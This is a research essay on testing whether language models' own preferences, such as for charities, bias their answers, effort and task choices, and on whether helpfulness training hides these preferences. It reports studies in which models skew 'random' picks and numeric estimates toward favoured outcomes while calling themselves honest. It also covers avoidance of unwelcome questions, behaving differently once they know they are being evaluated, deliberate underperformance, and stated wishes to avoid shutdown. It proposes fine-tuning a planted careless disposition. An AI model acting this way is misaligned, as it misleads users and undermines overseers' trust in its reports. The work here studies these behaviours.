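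The regression that Slama and colleagues used to compare the quiz with the agentic tasks has this limitation because it includes the type of task but not the individual question. It estimated Model C's preference effect as 0.02 in log-odds between its five most and five least preferred entities, or about 0.2 percentage points at 89% accuracy. The effect on individual questions could be larger.

The best remedy is to use the model's probabilities for "True" and "False". For each question, researchers take the log-odds of the correct answer when charity A gains, subtract the log-odds when charity B gains, and average the differences across questions. This measure has no sampling noise and detects even a shift from 99.1% to 99.5%, which would almost never change the answer. When only the model's text is available, researchers can ask each question many times and fit a logistic regression with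 a separate baseline for each question. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong then add no information, so it helps to choose questions of medium difficulty.

Working with individual questions also helps to remove a bias towards one answer. If charity B's name makes "no" more likely, it raises the log-odds of a correct answer when "no" is right and lowers them when "yes" is right. If both kinds of question get equal weight, a constant shift cancels out. The effect of carelessness would not cancel out, because it would lower the log-odds on both kinds.

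## Testing with tasks on which helpfulness takes no side

The easiest way to test whether helpfulness outweighs a preference is to keep the same model and change the task. Slama and colleagues suggest using ambiguous tasks, where a preference that helpfulness hides in the quiz should be easier to see.

The log-odds formula shows how much easier a leaning is to detect on these tasks. In the earlier example of ideal training, a leaning of 0.3 in each direction produced an accuracy gap of 0.4 percentage points, which would take nearly 7,000 answers per group to detect. If two answers earn the same reward and the model would otherwise pick them equally often, the same leaning would move the share of one answer from 42.6% to 57.4%, which would take only about 180 answers per group to detect.

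Helpfulness may not determine a model's decision if two answers are equally good, the model is allowed to choose its own task, no user needs the result, or the user has not said when to give up. Experiments from 2026 cover all four situations, though few are entirely neutral.

### Two equally good answers

In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (July 2026), a group of friends in Los Angeles can't agree on what to do the next day and asks the model to pick one of two activities at random. The researchers drew the pairs from a list of 100 activities, which each model had scored for how much it liked them. Random picks would not correlate with the scores, but for GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

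Giving the model a source of randomness did not always remove the bias. With a tool that returns the current time, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often read the time first and then decided what the number meant. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when it chose between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had scored at 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had scored at 20.5. In one run, it assigned even numbers to the mountain and got an even number. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and chose the mountain again. A coin-flip tool makes this harder to do, and the correlation for GPT-5.5 fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

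The request for a random choice isn't neutral, since following it means ignoring the model's preferences. But no single pick breaks the instruction, so training that scores one reply at a time has little to correct, and the model can keep favoring one of the activities.

The models may also have been trying to protect the friends. When the researchers asked how good each activity would be for the user, these scores predicted GPT-5.5's picks almost as well as its own liking did, with a correlation of 0.80. After controlling for the other score, liking was usually the better predictor, but the user's welfare was better for one setting of Claude Opus 4.8. A learned association could also explain much of the result, because the model only has to name one of two activities.

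Another experiment in *Value Leakage*, the Donation Bet, is harder to explain that way because the answer is a number. A user asks for an accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to "some good cause", and otherwise to "some bad cause". A second prompt keeps the threshold but swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median answer when the prompt mentions no bet, so estimates on either side are easy to defend.

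A model that ignored the bet would give an answer that helps the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. As Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned, its typical estimate rose from 8% above the threshold to 12% above it when a high number helped the good cause, and fell from the threshold to 12% below it when a low number did. Claude models often wrote while reasoning that they were giving an honest estimate, so asking a model whether the bet influenced it would be a poor substitute for comparing the two prompts.

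Both prompts contain the same words, so a general reaction to "good cause" or "bad cause" would not push the estimates in opposite directions. The consequence of the answer therefore matters, but it's less clear whether the estimates reflect the model's own preference or the user's. The reasoning of Qwen3.6, an open model, includes 'The user wants a "good cause" donation', which suggests it was trying to please the user.

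The bias was also much rarer when the researchers replaced the two causes with real charities. They tried five pairs on four models and found a bias only in the Claude models, which favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. They had not first measured how the models rank these charities, so the other models may have had no preference to reveal. These results therefore don't count strongly against outweighing.

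### A free choice between tasks

*AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) required 20 models from ten providers to do the tasks they chose. Nahum and colleagues also told models to choose a task and do it, but kept only the choice and studied the work separately.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 or 40 items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models, although the trend was statistically clear only among those that always reason before answering.

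The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write on any topic and had another model invent questions that would prompt similar texts, such as what is so special about fungi. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of real question, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments were unpopular with all 20 models.

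Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. The average effect was 310 Elo points, meaning that a model would choose an otherwise similar question with a more welcome answer 86% of the time. The user misses out on an honest reply even though the model hasn't flattered anyone.

*AI Revealed Preferences* calls many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, which many customers want to automate. Saving tokens can't explain the choices either, because the models were less inclined to shorten creative tasks. Reflecting on abstract subjects seems to have little to do with what post-training rewards, and nothing obvious in training explains the models' preference against real estate tasks.

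This argument shows only that an explanation is missing, so training may still have played a part. A program can check the answers to all the tedious tasks but not the creative ones. A model trained on checkable problems might have learned that 160 conversions without written working carry a higher risk of error than 80. However, the aversion is stronger in more capable models, which presumably make fewer errors, and this counts against that explanation. Raters may also have rewarded thoughtful prose, which would make leisure questions attractive. The researchers had no base models to compare with, so they could not tell which preferences existed before post-training. They suspect that RLHF caused the covert sycophancy.

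A choice between tasks is not always neutral either. The models preferred questions where a good answer could help a lot (by 204 Elo points) and avoided those where an answer might do harm (by 120 points). We would expect training for helpfulness and harmlessness to produce both preferences.

To use this design for the charities, researchers could offer two equally difficult tasks, one earning money for charity A and the other for charity B, and then swap the charities. They would also have to swap the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Llama 3.3 70B did so by odds of 257 to 1 on the occupational tasks in *AI Revealed Preferences*. To find out whether a model also works harder for charity A, researchers would have to assign the tasks at random and compare the results.

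### Work that no user needs

A test can also use tasks whose result doesn't matter to the user. *AI Revealed Preferences* told models they had free time and gave them a command line and web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. When the same models could only write, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative in tone. These results show what models do without a request, but activities this varied are hard to compare between beneficiaries.

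Economic games give more comparable results. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) gave a model $10 and let it send any whole-dollar amount to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it. In a variant, the other player could return nothing, so the amount sent measures generosity more directly. No user asks for help in either game, and no amount is the correct answer.

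Kumar and colleagues had first fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that describe AI users as either helpful to others or exploitative, so their results don't concern natural preferences. But one of their controls would be useful for studying those. Copies trained on the exploitative descriptions were shown the record of a player who had returned very little. They sent that player $0.08 on average, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The displayed amounts were identical, so the copies must have been responding to whether a player or a device controlled the return.

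The games also show why researchers should measure expectations separately. After ten generous exchanges with an AI user, the copies trained on the exploitative descriptions sent $3.70 and those trained on the helpful ones sent about $8.60. Both groups expected almost the same return, so a difference in expectations could not explain the gap.

### How long to persist

When a tool keeps failing, a helpful assistant could reasonably try again or report the problem. An exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* uses such a case. The user asks the model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, but the payment tool always returns an error. The researchers count how many times the model tries before it gives up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay the Humane League, an animal charity, and then asked the user whether to continue.

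All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. The researchers separately asked how much each model would like a small donation to each recipient. The correlation between this score and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most persistent when they could choose the recipient, even though the researchers had assigned those same recipients in other runs. When Gemini could choose, it still hadn't given up in 68% of runs when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns.

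This is the closest published result to showing that a model's preferences affect its effort, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did 50 runs per recipient and excluded refusals to keep persistence separate from willingness to help. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Trump campaign in 47 of 50 runs, so its average for that recipient comes from three runs. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.8. The experiment also can't distinguish a reaction to the recipient's name from a preference about who gets the money.

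### Why the quiz and the writing competition found less

Preferences had little effect on accuracy in the quiz and no reliable effect on writing quality in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The results in *Value Leakage* don't contradict this, because the tasks differ in several ways.

In the quiz, a model could only act against charity B by getting an answer wrong, which would lose the user the prize. In the Donation Bet, the model can choose among many plausible numbers without the user noticing. It also controls the outcome completely, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. The outweighing explanation predicts these differences. *Value Leakage* also tested whether models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities because of their values, and found no such effect in current models.

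But the contrast between outcomes was also larger. A good cause and a bad one differ more than two charities do, and most pairs of real charities produced no bias. Persistence is also a more sensitive measure, because a count of attempts can vary far more than a true-or-false answer.

The minimal reasoning in the quiz is a less likely explanation, because higher reasoning settings generally reduced the bias measured in *Value Leakage*. But the bias also grew between the first and last estimates within a model's reasoning. Changing only one feature of the quiz at a time would be more informative than comparing these studies.

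### Reversing the consequence

The design below is a proposal for separating a preference over outcomes from a reaction to a name. It has no results yet, and the numbers are invented. The most similar published design is the Donation Bet, which also keeps the wording the same and reverses what the answer causes.

The model gets a difficult puzzle with a checkable solution. The prompt states that nobody needs the solution and that the model may stop at any time, so giving up does not harm the user. In one version, charity B is due to receive $1,000, and solving the puzzle moves the money to charity A. In the other version, the charities are swapped. Both prompts name both charities, so a reaction to the names alone should not make accuracy differ between the versions, but a preference about which charity gets the money should.

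Researchers should also balance the order of the names. "From B to A" puts B first and "from A to B" puts A first, so they should add "to A from B" and "to B from A". The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in each version. The last column is the average for transfers to A minus the average for transfers to B.

| What affects accuracy | "From B to A" | "To A from B" | "From A to B" | "To B from A" | Difference |
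|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the charities | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| A reaction to the names | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Which name comes first | 68 | 72 | 72 | 68 | 0 |
| A preference for A having the money | 73 | 73 | 67 | 67 | 6 |
| That preference and the order of names | 71 | 75 | 69 | 65 | 6 |

In the third row, researchers who used only "from B to A" and "from A to B" would find accuracies of 68% and 72% and wrongly conclude that the model prefers charity B. Balancing the test across all four versions cancels out this difference. Detecting a difference of six points would take about 900 independent answers for each direction of transfer.

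One kind of association could still produce a difference. A sentence in which a much-praised charity loses money may read like bad news, and text that follows bad news may be of lower quality. Researchers can check this with a second pair of prompts that describe who gains and who loses in almost the same words, but in which the money moves whether or not the model solves the puzzle. Suppose accuracy is then 71% when the money goes to A and 69% when it goes to B. Two of the six points would come from a reaction to the news, and the other four would depend on what success achieves. Confirming those four points takes more data, about 4,100 answers in each of the four conditions.

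The test should use many pairs of charities and fix the preferred one in each pair in advance, based on the model's own ranking. If the ranking drives the effect, the difference should be larger for charities far apart in the ranking and close to zero for neighbours.

### How the reversed test can mislead

The model may work towards what it thinks the user wants. If it assumes most people would rather support charity A, it could solve more puzzles for A out of helpfulness. In one version of the Donation Bet, the estimate decided only whether the user or his friend would pick the charity, and the Claude models leaned towards letting the user pick. Telling the model that the user doesn't mind who gets the money may not prevent this. A better check is to say that the user prefers charity A in half of the prompts and charity B in the other half, independently of which charity gets the money if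 the model succeeds. Researchers could then estimate the effect of the user's wish separately.

Safety training could also lead a model to treat one direction as harmful. Taking money from a children's hospital to fund a lobbying group might look wrong to a model with no particular attachment to the hospital. Pairs of similar charities reduce this risk, but a model may also have little preference between them. Of the four such pairs in *Value Leakage*, only UNICEF and the Red Cross produced a bias.

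*Value Leakage* suggests a related explanation for its results. Developers train models to put some values above a user's instructions, for instance by refusing dangerous requests, and this habit may spread to cases where developers didn't intend it. Post-training would then have created the effect, and the results would not show whether helpfulness training had hidden a preference.

A model may also recognise the experiment. When the Donation Bet began with a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A puzzle whose solution moves money between charities is at least as artificial, and the model has no assurance that the donation will be made, so finding no difference might only mean that the model recognised the test. *AI Revealed Preferences* considers this less of a problem for its own experiments, because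 the models really had to do the tasks they chose and no choice was obviously the right one.

Even a clean result would not settle whether helpfulness training hides a model's preferences. Suppose a model's success rate on puzzles is six percentage points higher when success helps charity A, but it answers the ordinary quiz equally well for both charities. We would expect this if helpfulness outweighs the model's preference on the quiz. But a model with no helpfulness training could show the same pattern, because pretraining also teaches a model to continue a question with its correct answer, and the preference could be too weak to change a clear right answer. To rule this out, researchers need copies of the model with less helpfulness training.

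## Testing one model at several strengths of helpfulness training

Researchers could test the charity example by training several copies of a model from the same starting point, each with a different strength of helpfulness training, and giving them all the quiz. No published study appears to have done this with a natural preference and measured task performance, though another literature search would be worthwhile before running one. Several studies have run parts of the experiment.

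### The procedure

1. Take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's parameters, from after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training.
2. Train copies of it on helpfulness data at several strengths, from almost none to more than developers normally use.
3. For each copy, train a control equally long on pairs of answers whose labels have nothing to do with helpfulness.
4. Confirm on new prompts that helpfulness rose with training strength and did not rise in the controls.
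5. Elicit the ranking of the charities again from every copy.
6. Measure the preference effect in every copy, and also its accuracy when the prompt mentions no charity.

A base model has had less helpfulness training than any later checkpoint, but it often can't do the test. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models survey questions with numbered answers. The models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever it said. The researchers concluded that these answers were not preferences, and began all their training with supervised fine-tuning so that the models would learn the format.

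But supervised fine-tuning can itself change a model's preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models at regular intervals during training and asked each copy 550 questions on eleven contested topics. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and replies, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points.

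A series that starts after supervised fine-tuning can't show what that stage did. If fine-tuning created the ranking or already outweighed it, every copy will share the result. Running the series from two checkpoints fine-tuned on different instructions would help check this. Even a base model would not be completely free of assistant behavior. Some base models often refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on only harmless mathematics examples, so they presumably picked up some of an assistant's habits in pretraining.

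The controls show what further training does regardless of its content. For example, each training pair could contain two equally useful answers, with the one in British spelling always labelled as better. If the preference effect shrinks as much in these controls as in the helpfulness series, helpfulness is probably not the cause. But a model may learn a spelling rule quickly, after which DPO gives each pair less weight. The control would then change less than the helpfulness copy over the same number of steps. Researchers should therefore also compare copies that have moved equally far from the starting checkpoint.

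### What to vary

Researchers can vary the strength of training in at least four ways.

| What varies | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| β | All copies see the same data for the same number of steps | The effect on a real training run is hard to predict |
| Number of steps | One run can supply the whole series | Copies saved early have seen less data and have not finished the run |
| Number of pairs | Each copy completes a full run | Small datasets cover fewer subjects, or repeat the same pairs more often |
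| Share of helpfulness pairs | The amount of data and the number of steps stay the same | The other pairs have effects of their own |

In the RLHF formula, a lower β allows a larger change. Bhatia and colleagues found this pattern with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, but they report that with DPO a smaller β changed the models' stances less. One possible reason is that the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and a real run stops earlier. In DPO, the gradient from each preference pair is proportional to β, so a run with a low β could change the model less in the same number of steps, although common optimisers rescale the steps, which cancels part of this effect. If researchers ordered their copies by β alone, they might get the order backwards.

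Varying the number of steps takes the least compute, but the timing of the checkpoints matters. In the WildChat example, which used supervised fine-tuning, the probability of a neutral answer was close to its peak after 9% of the steps. If preference training follows a similar course, checkpoints saved at even intervals would miss most of the change. Developers also usually reduce the size of the adjustments towards the end of a run. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't been through this phase, so it differs from a model that completed a shorter run.

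Liu and colleagues trained models on survey questions for which the most common answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, lie on opposite sides of the scale. They made eleven versions of the training data, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The remaining examples had the other group's answer. When the models answered reworded training questions without reasoning first, they exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. On questions that training had not covered, changing the share affected the models' answers mainly between 30% and 70%.

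A helpfulness series could work the same way, with the labels reversed on the remaining pairs so that a 50% share gives no net push toward helpfulness. But if helpfulness behaves like these opinions, copies trained on shares of 80%, 90% and 100% might hardly differ. Using unrelated pairs for the remainder instead would avoid training copies to be unhelpful, but those pairs could change the model in other ways.

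Helpful-only models may be a poor choice for the top of the series. Developers train them to comply with every request, for instance so that evaluators can test dangerous capabilities without refusals. This training rewards unconditional compliance rather than better answers to ordinary questions, and it can have side effects. Researchers who tested such models in 2026 found some that gave malicious advice or validated users' delusions, and some that expressed regret after complying. One helpful-only model also did arithmetic badly on purpose more often than the ordinary version when good results would have obstructed a goal in its instructions. A model like this might answer quiz questions more or less accurately depending on the donation because it is trying to serve what it takes to be the user's goal, and this would look like a preference for a charity.

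### Reporting how far each copy moved

Because β doesn't determine how much a model changes, researchers should report the divergence each copy reached. They can estimate it from the copy's answers to new prompts. These should include quiz questions as well as ordinary requests, because a copy may have changed a lot in conversation but little on the quiz.

Even with ideal training, evenly spaced values of β don't give evenly spaced copies. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and the reward favours one of them by 0.2.

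| β | Log-odds of the better answer | Probability of the better answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.69 |

Between the last two rows, the log-odds more than double but the divergence hardly rises, because here it can't exceed 0.69. A series of copies could therefore look almost identical in divergence while the pull towards good answers was still growing, so it would help to report both the divergence and how strongly each copy favours the better answer in new pairs.

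Divergence also matters when researchers compare training methods. Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset of paired answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they trained the Llama model to prefer the supportive answers, DPO raised its support for immigration by 53 points and PPO didn't change it. They attribute the PPO result to its divergence penalty. But their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO, so PPO's smaller adjustments may not have moved the model far enough to change its support.

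The same problem affects a result about removing preferences. Liu and colleagues gave models a clear political leaning through supervised fine-tuning, then trained them further on balanced data. More supervised fine-tuning brought every model close to neutral, whereas DPO left them close to their original leaning. This fits the formula, in which training adds to a leaning without removing it. But supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO. Comparing the methods at equal divergence would show how much of the difference comes from the methods.

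Helpfulness needs its own measurement, because a copy can move far from the starting checkpoint without becoming more helpful. Judges can compare the copy's answers to new prompts with those of the starting checkpoint, but the result can depend on the judge. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) scored the helpfulness of several models with a reward model and with GPT-4o. The reward model scored a version of Llama 3.2 3B trained with a method called Safe-RLHF above one trained with Reward Soup, by 0.94 to 0.46, but GPT-4o scored it lower, by 5.36 to 5.55. A series should therefore have at least two judges, none of which supplied the training labels.

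### A plan with six settings and three seeds

The following plan uses DPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first use a few short pilot runs to find six values of β that produce clearly different levels of helpfulness on new prompts. They then train three copies at each value with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data. The 18 helpfulness copies, 18 controls and the untouched starting checkpoint make 37 models to test.

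Saving each training run at several points requires little more than storage and gives researchers a second series of copies, which differ in training steps rather than β. If the preference effect changes with helpfulness in the same way in both series, the result is less likely to depend on how the researchers varied the strength of training.

The compute for the main steps can be estimated roughly. DPO takes about eight arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), six to train the model and two to run the reference model. Reading a prompt takes about two. The table assumes that an H100, a common chip for training language models, does 400 trillion useful operations a second.

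| Part | Amount of work | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 36 runs with 60,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens | 96 |
| Quiz | 37 models, 9,427 questions for each of 72 names, 250 tokens per prompt | 70 |

Real runs are less efficient than the estimate assumes, and the pilot runs, rankings and helpfulness tests add to the total. Even at three times the estimate, the experiment would take about 500 hours, or $1,500 at $3 an hour. Reversing the consequence of a correct answer would add another 70 hours to the estimate before tripling. A model with 70 billion parameters would cost about nine times as much, and RLHF would cost more than DPO because the model has to write new answers throughout training.

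Three seeds per setting is a small number, but all 18 helpfulness copies contribute to the estimate of the trend. If copies trained at the same setting typically differed by 0.1 in their log-odds gap, and the settings were evenly spaced, the plan could detect a change of about 0.2 between the weakest and strongest settings. Adding seeds would not show whether the result holds for other starting models, which might have different preferences or respond differently to training.

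### What existing experiments have varied

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) is an early study that compared models trained with different numbers of RLHF steps. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration and more often said they wanted to avoid being shut down. Preference training can therefore strengthen the preferences a model states. The study measured stated views, so it doesn't show whether those views affected how well the models did unrelated work.

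Bhatia and colleagues found that stances changed less when they continued training on two ordinary preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They describe these changes as minimal, and many were, but some were larger. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised support for action on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a method similar to DPO that has no reference model, raised it by 27. The researchers think the changes were generally small because both answers in an ordinary pair usually take the same side. DPO changed stances far more when they used their own dataset, in which the two answers take opposing sides.

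This suggests that a ranking of charities will often stay the same after helpfulness training, because few pairs pit one charity's supporters against another's. But the outweighing and association explanations both predict a stable ranking, so finding one would not help us choose between them.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) compared types of training rather than strengths. It tested the original Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, against versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives some results for the largest model.

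| Measure | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with statements that stereotype a group | 37.5% | 86.0% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Failed to recognise a wrong act as wrong | 37.8% | 21.1% | 20.5% | 53.9% |
| Chose the true answer from several | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

Training seems to have made the model more prejudiced and, except with DPO, better at recognising wrong acts. But to measure both, Li and colleagues only compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's first word. "Yes" counted as prejudice in the first test and as the right answer in the second. A model that had merely become more inclined to say "yes" would therefore have seemed more prejudiced and better at recognising wrong acts, as happened with supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data made the models readier to agree with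 users. The DPO results need another explanation, since DPO made the model say "yes" more often in the first test but less often in the second.

Such a possible shift is another reason to balance the quiz between "yes" and "no" answers. The effect of training can also depend on the model's size. PPO made the smallest Pythia model's continuations of toxic prompts much less toxic, but it made the two largest models' continuations more toxic. A pilot on a tiny model could therefore show the opposite of what happens in a larger one.

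Researchers can also start with public checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of its Tülu 3 and Olmo models taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Testing these requires no training and could show which tasks or names produce the largest preference effects. But each stage uses its own data and method, so the checkpoints don't differ only in the strength of helpfulness training. If the preference effect disappeared in the last stage, for example, rewards for correct answers would be a more likely cause than training for helpfulness.

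### Changing the strength without retraining

Given a starting checkpoint and a trained copy, one can make a series by mixing their parameters. If $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before helpfulness training and $\theta_1$ for those after it, the mixture is

$$\theta_\alpha=\theta_0+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the starting checkpoint, 1 gives the trained copy, and 0.5 keeps half of the change. A mixture may not work well, so each one needs the same tests of helpfulness and competence as a trained copy.

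Liu and colleagues used this method on models that had first learned one party's answers and then the other's. They halved the change from the final training stage and counted how many of the answers that matched the new party returned to the old one. This happened to 59% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, and 48% in models that had gone the other way. Where both stages had favoured the same party, almost no answers changed. More answers returned after DPO (94% and 59% for the two directions) than after a second round of supervised fine-tuning (38% and 39%).

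This is the closest published result to weakening a later stage of training and seeing an earlier preference return, but it doesn't show that the finished model still had the earlier preference. Suppose the final stage raises a model's log-odds of giving the Democratic answer from −3 to 2. Keeping half of that change would put them near −0.5, so the Republican answer would again be more likely. This could happen whether the final stage had added something on top of the old leaning or replaced it, because halving the change would also undo half of the replacement.

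Liu and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers with prompts. They told the models to ignore the question and give the other party's answer. This changed 39% of answers in models that had gone from neutral to Democratic, but only 2% in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, even though the second group's earlier training had favoured the answers the prompt asked for. Prompting a model to change its answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether it once had a different preference.

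#### Helpfulness vectors

Liang and colleagues instead adjust helpfulness by adding a vector to the model's parameters. To make the vector, they train one copy of the model with DPO to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair, and another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives the helpfulness vector $\phi$. They make a harmlessness vector the same way and add both to the original model. In their main tests they add each vector at full size, but one can first multiply it by any number $\eta$, which takes seconds. They report that changing $\eta$ shifts the model's helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly.

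To test for a hidden preference, researchers could leave out the harmlessness vector and subtract the helpfulness vector from the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{weakened}}=\theta_1-\eta\,\phi$$

Mixing checkpoints brings back part of the earlier model, but subtracting the vector doesn't have to. The two copies used to compute the vector should both start from the finished model and train on pairs unrelated to charities. If training had erased the preference, neither copy would have it, and the difference between them would be unlikely to restore it. If helpfulness had only outweighed the preference, subtracting the vector should reveal it.

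A vector trained on swapped labels may also capture traits other than helpfulness. The copy that learns to prefer worse answers could become careless or incoherent, so subtracting the vector might lower accuracy for every charity. Researchers would need to repeat the procedure with vectors from several training runs and with a control vector from the spelling pairs.

#### Mixing probabilities while the model writes

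Decoding-time realignment leaves both sets of parameters unchanged and combines the two models' probabilities as they write an answer. It follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Dividing β by a number $\lambda$ multiplies the reward term by $\lambda$, and the result is the same as a weighted mixture of the reference model and the trained model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^{*}(y\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

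Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 imitates a model trained with twice the β. The equation holds for whole answers and ideal training, but in practice programs apply it one token at a time, which is only approximate for longer texts.

The method is convenient for essays but adds little to a quiz with one-word answers. On such a quiz, the mixture's log-odds are a weighted average of the two models' log-odds, and so is the preference effect. If the effect is 0.6 in the reference model and zero in the trained model, it will be 0.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. All of that 0.3 comes from the reference model, even though the preference seems to return as helpfulness weakens. Any effect that remains in the trained model has to be measured from that model's own log-odds.

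### Weaker copies may not follow the instructions

Copies with less helpfulness training are usually worse at following instructions, and this alone can change the preference effect. A copy can only favour charity A if it connects its answer to the donation. Suppose that, in every copy, the preference adds 0.6 to the log-odds whenever the copy makes this connection. If the weakest copy makes it for half of the questions and the strongest for 95%, the average gap will rise from 0.30 to 0.57. Training would then seem to have created much of the preference, even though the preference was equally strong in every copy.

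The opposite error is also possible. If outweighing shrinks the gap in percentage points while better understanding widens it, the two could cancel out, leaving a flat line that looks like evidence against both. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the preference effect only on questions where every copy correctly identifies who will receive the money. They can also start the series with a checkpoint that nearly always does so, even if that means leaving out the copies with the least training.

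Li and colleagues found that the smallest models can do worse than guessing. Each of their questions about common misconceptions had about five possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. The original model with 70 million parameters was right 4.4% of the time, and it answered none correctly after supervised fine-tuning or PPO. These models probably often failed to give a valid answer at all, so any difference between charities in such copies would be weak evidence about preferences.

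Another control could separate instruction following from other parts of helpfulness. In each training pair, both answers would be equally informative, but only the chosen one would obey a simple instruction, such as to use exactly three sentences. If the preference effect changed as much in this control as in the main series, better instruction following would be enough to explain the change. Instruction following can't be fully separated from helpfulness, though, because raters count it as part of being helpful.

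### Helpfulness data may carry preferences

More training could also change the preference itself. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that leaving charities out of the data may not prevent this. They had pairs of models with opposite leanings each answer 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained smaller models to reproduce the answers. Although none of the questions were about opinions, the smaller models came to differ in the same direction as their teachers. This happened with all three kinds of questions and all three smaller models, two of which came from different model families than the teachers.

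The researchers had trained the teachers to have unusually strong leanings, and the smaller models learned to copy answers instead of choosing between two. The effect could therefore be weaker in ordinary DPO. But other language models often write or label helpfulness data, so a copy of the model trained on more of that data could develop a larger preference effect even if helpfulness itself had no influence.

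As a precaution, researchers could have the starting checkpoint write both answers in every pair, so that another model's preferences can enter only through the labels. They could then train two series on the same answers, one labelled by each of two judges that rank the charities differently. If each series moves towards its own judge's ranking, the data is creating preferences. If both series keep the original ranking and show the same change in the preference effect, the change is more likely to come from helpfulness.

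## Testing with a disposition installed beforehand

Suppose every copy in a training-strength series answers the quiz equally well for both charities. The model may never have had a preference for charity A, or supervised fine-tuning may have hidden or erased one before the series began. The test may also have missed a preference that was still there. We can't tell which of these happened because we don't know what the model preferred to begin with.

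Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by installing a disposition, such as carelessness whenever charity B benefits, and confirming it is there before helpfulness training begins. They can also make it much stronger than a natural preference, so the test needs less data. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% takes about 200 answers per group, while detecting a gap as small as Model C's in the quiz takes about 43,000.

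### The procedure and its controls

The charities should be invented, because a model may already have associations with real ones.

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on quiz questions, with careless answers whenever charity B gains. Fine-tune a second copy, the sham, on just as many careless answers, divided equally between the charities.
2. Check on new questions and new kinds of task that the first copy is careless only for charity B, and that the sham treats both charities alike.
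3. Train both copies on helpfulness data that mentions no charities. Train duplicates of both on neutral data, such as the British spelling pairs described earlier.
4. Measure the accuracy gap again, and check that the helpfulness training made the models more helpful.
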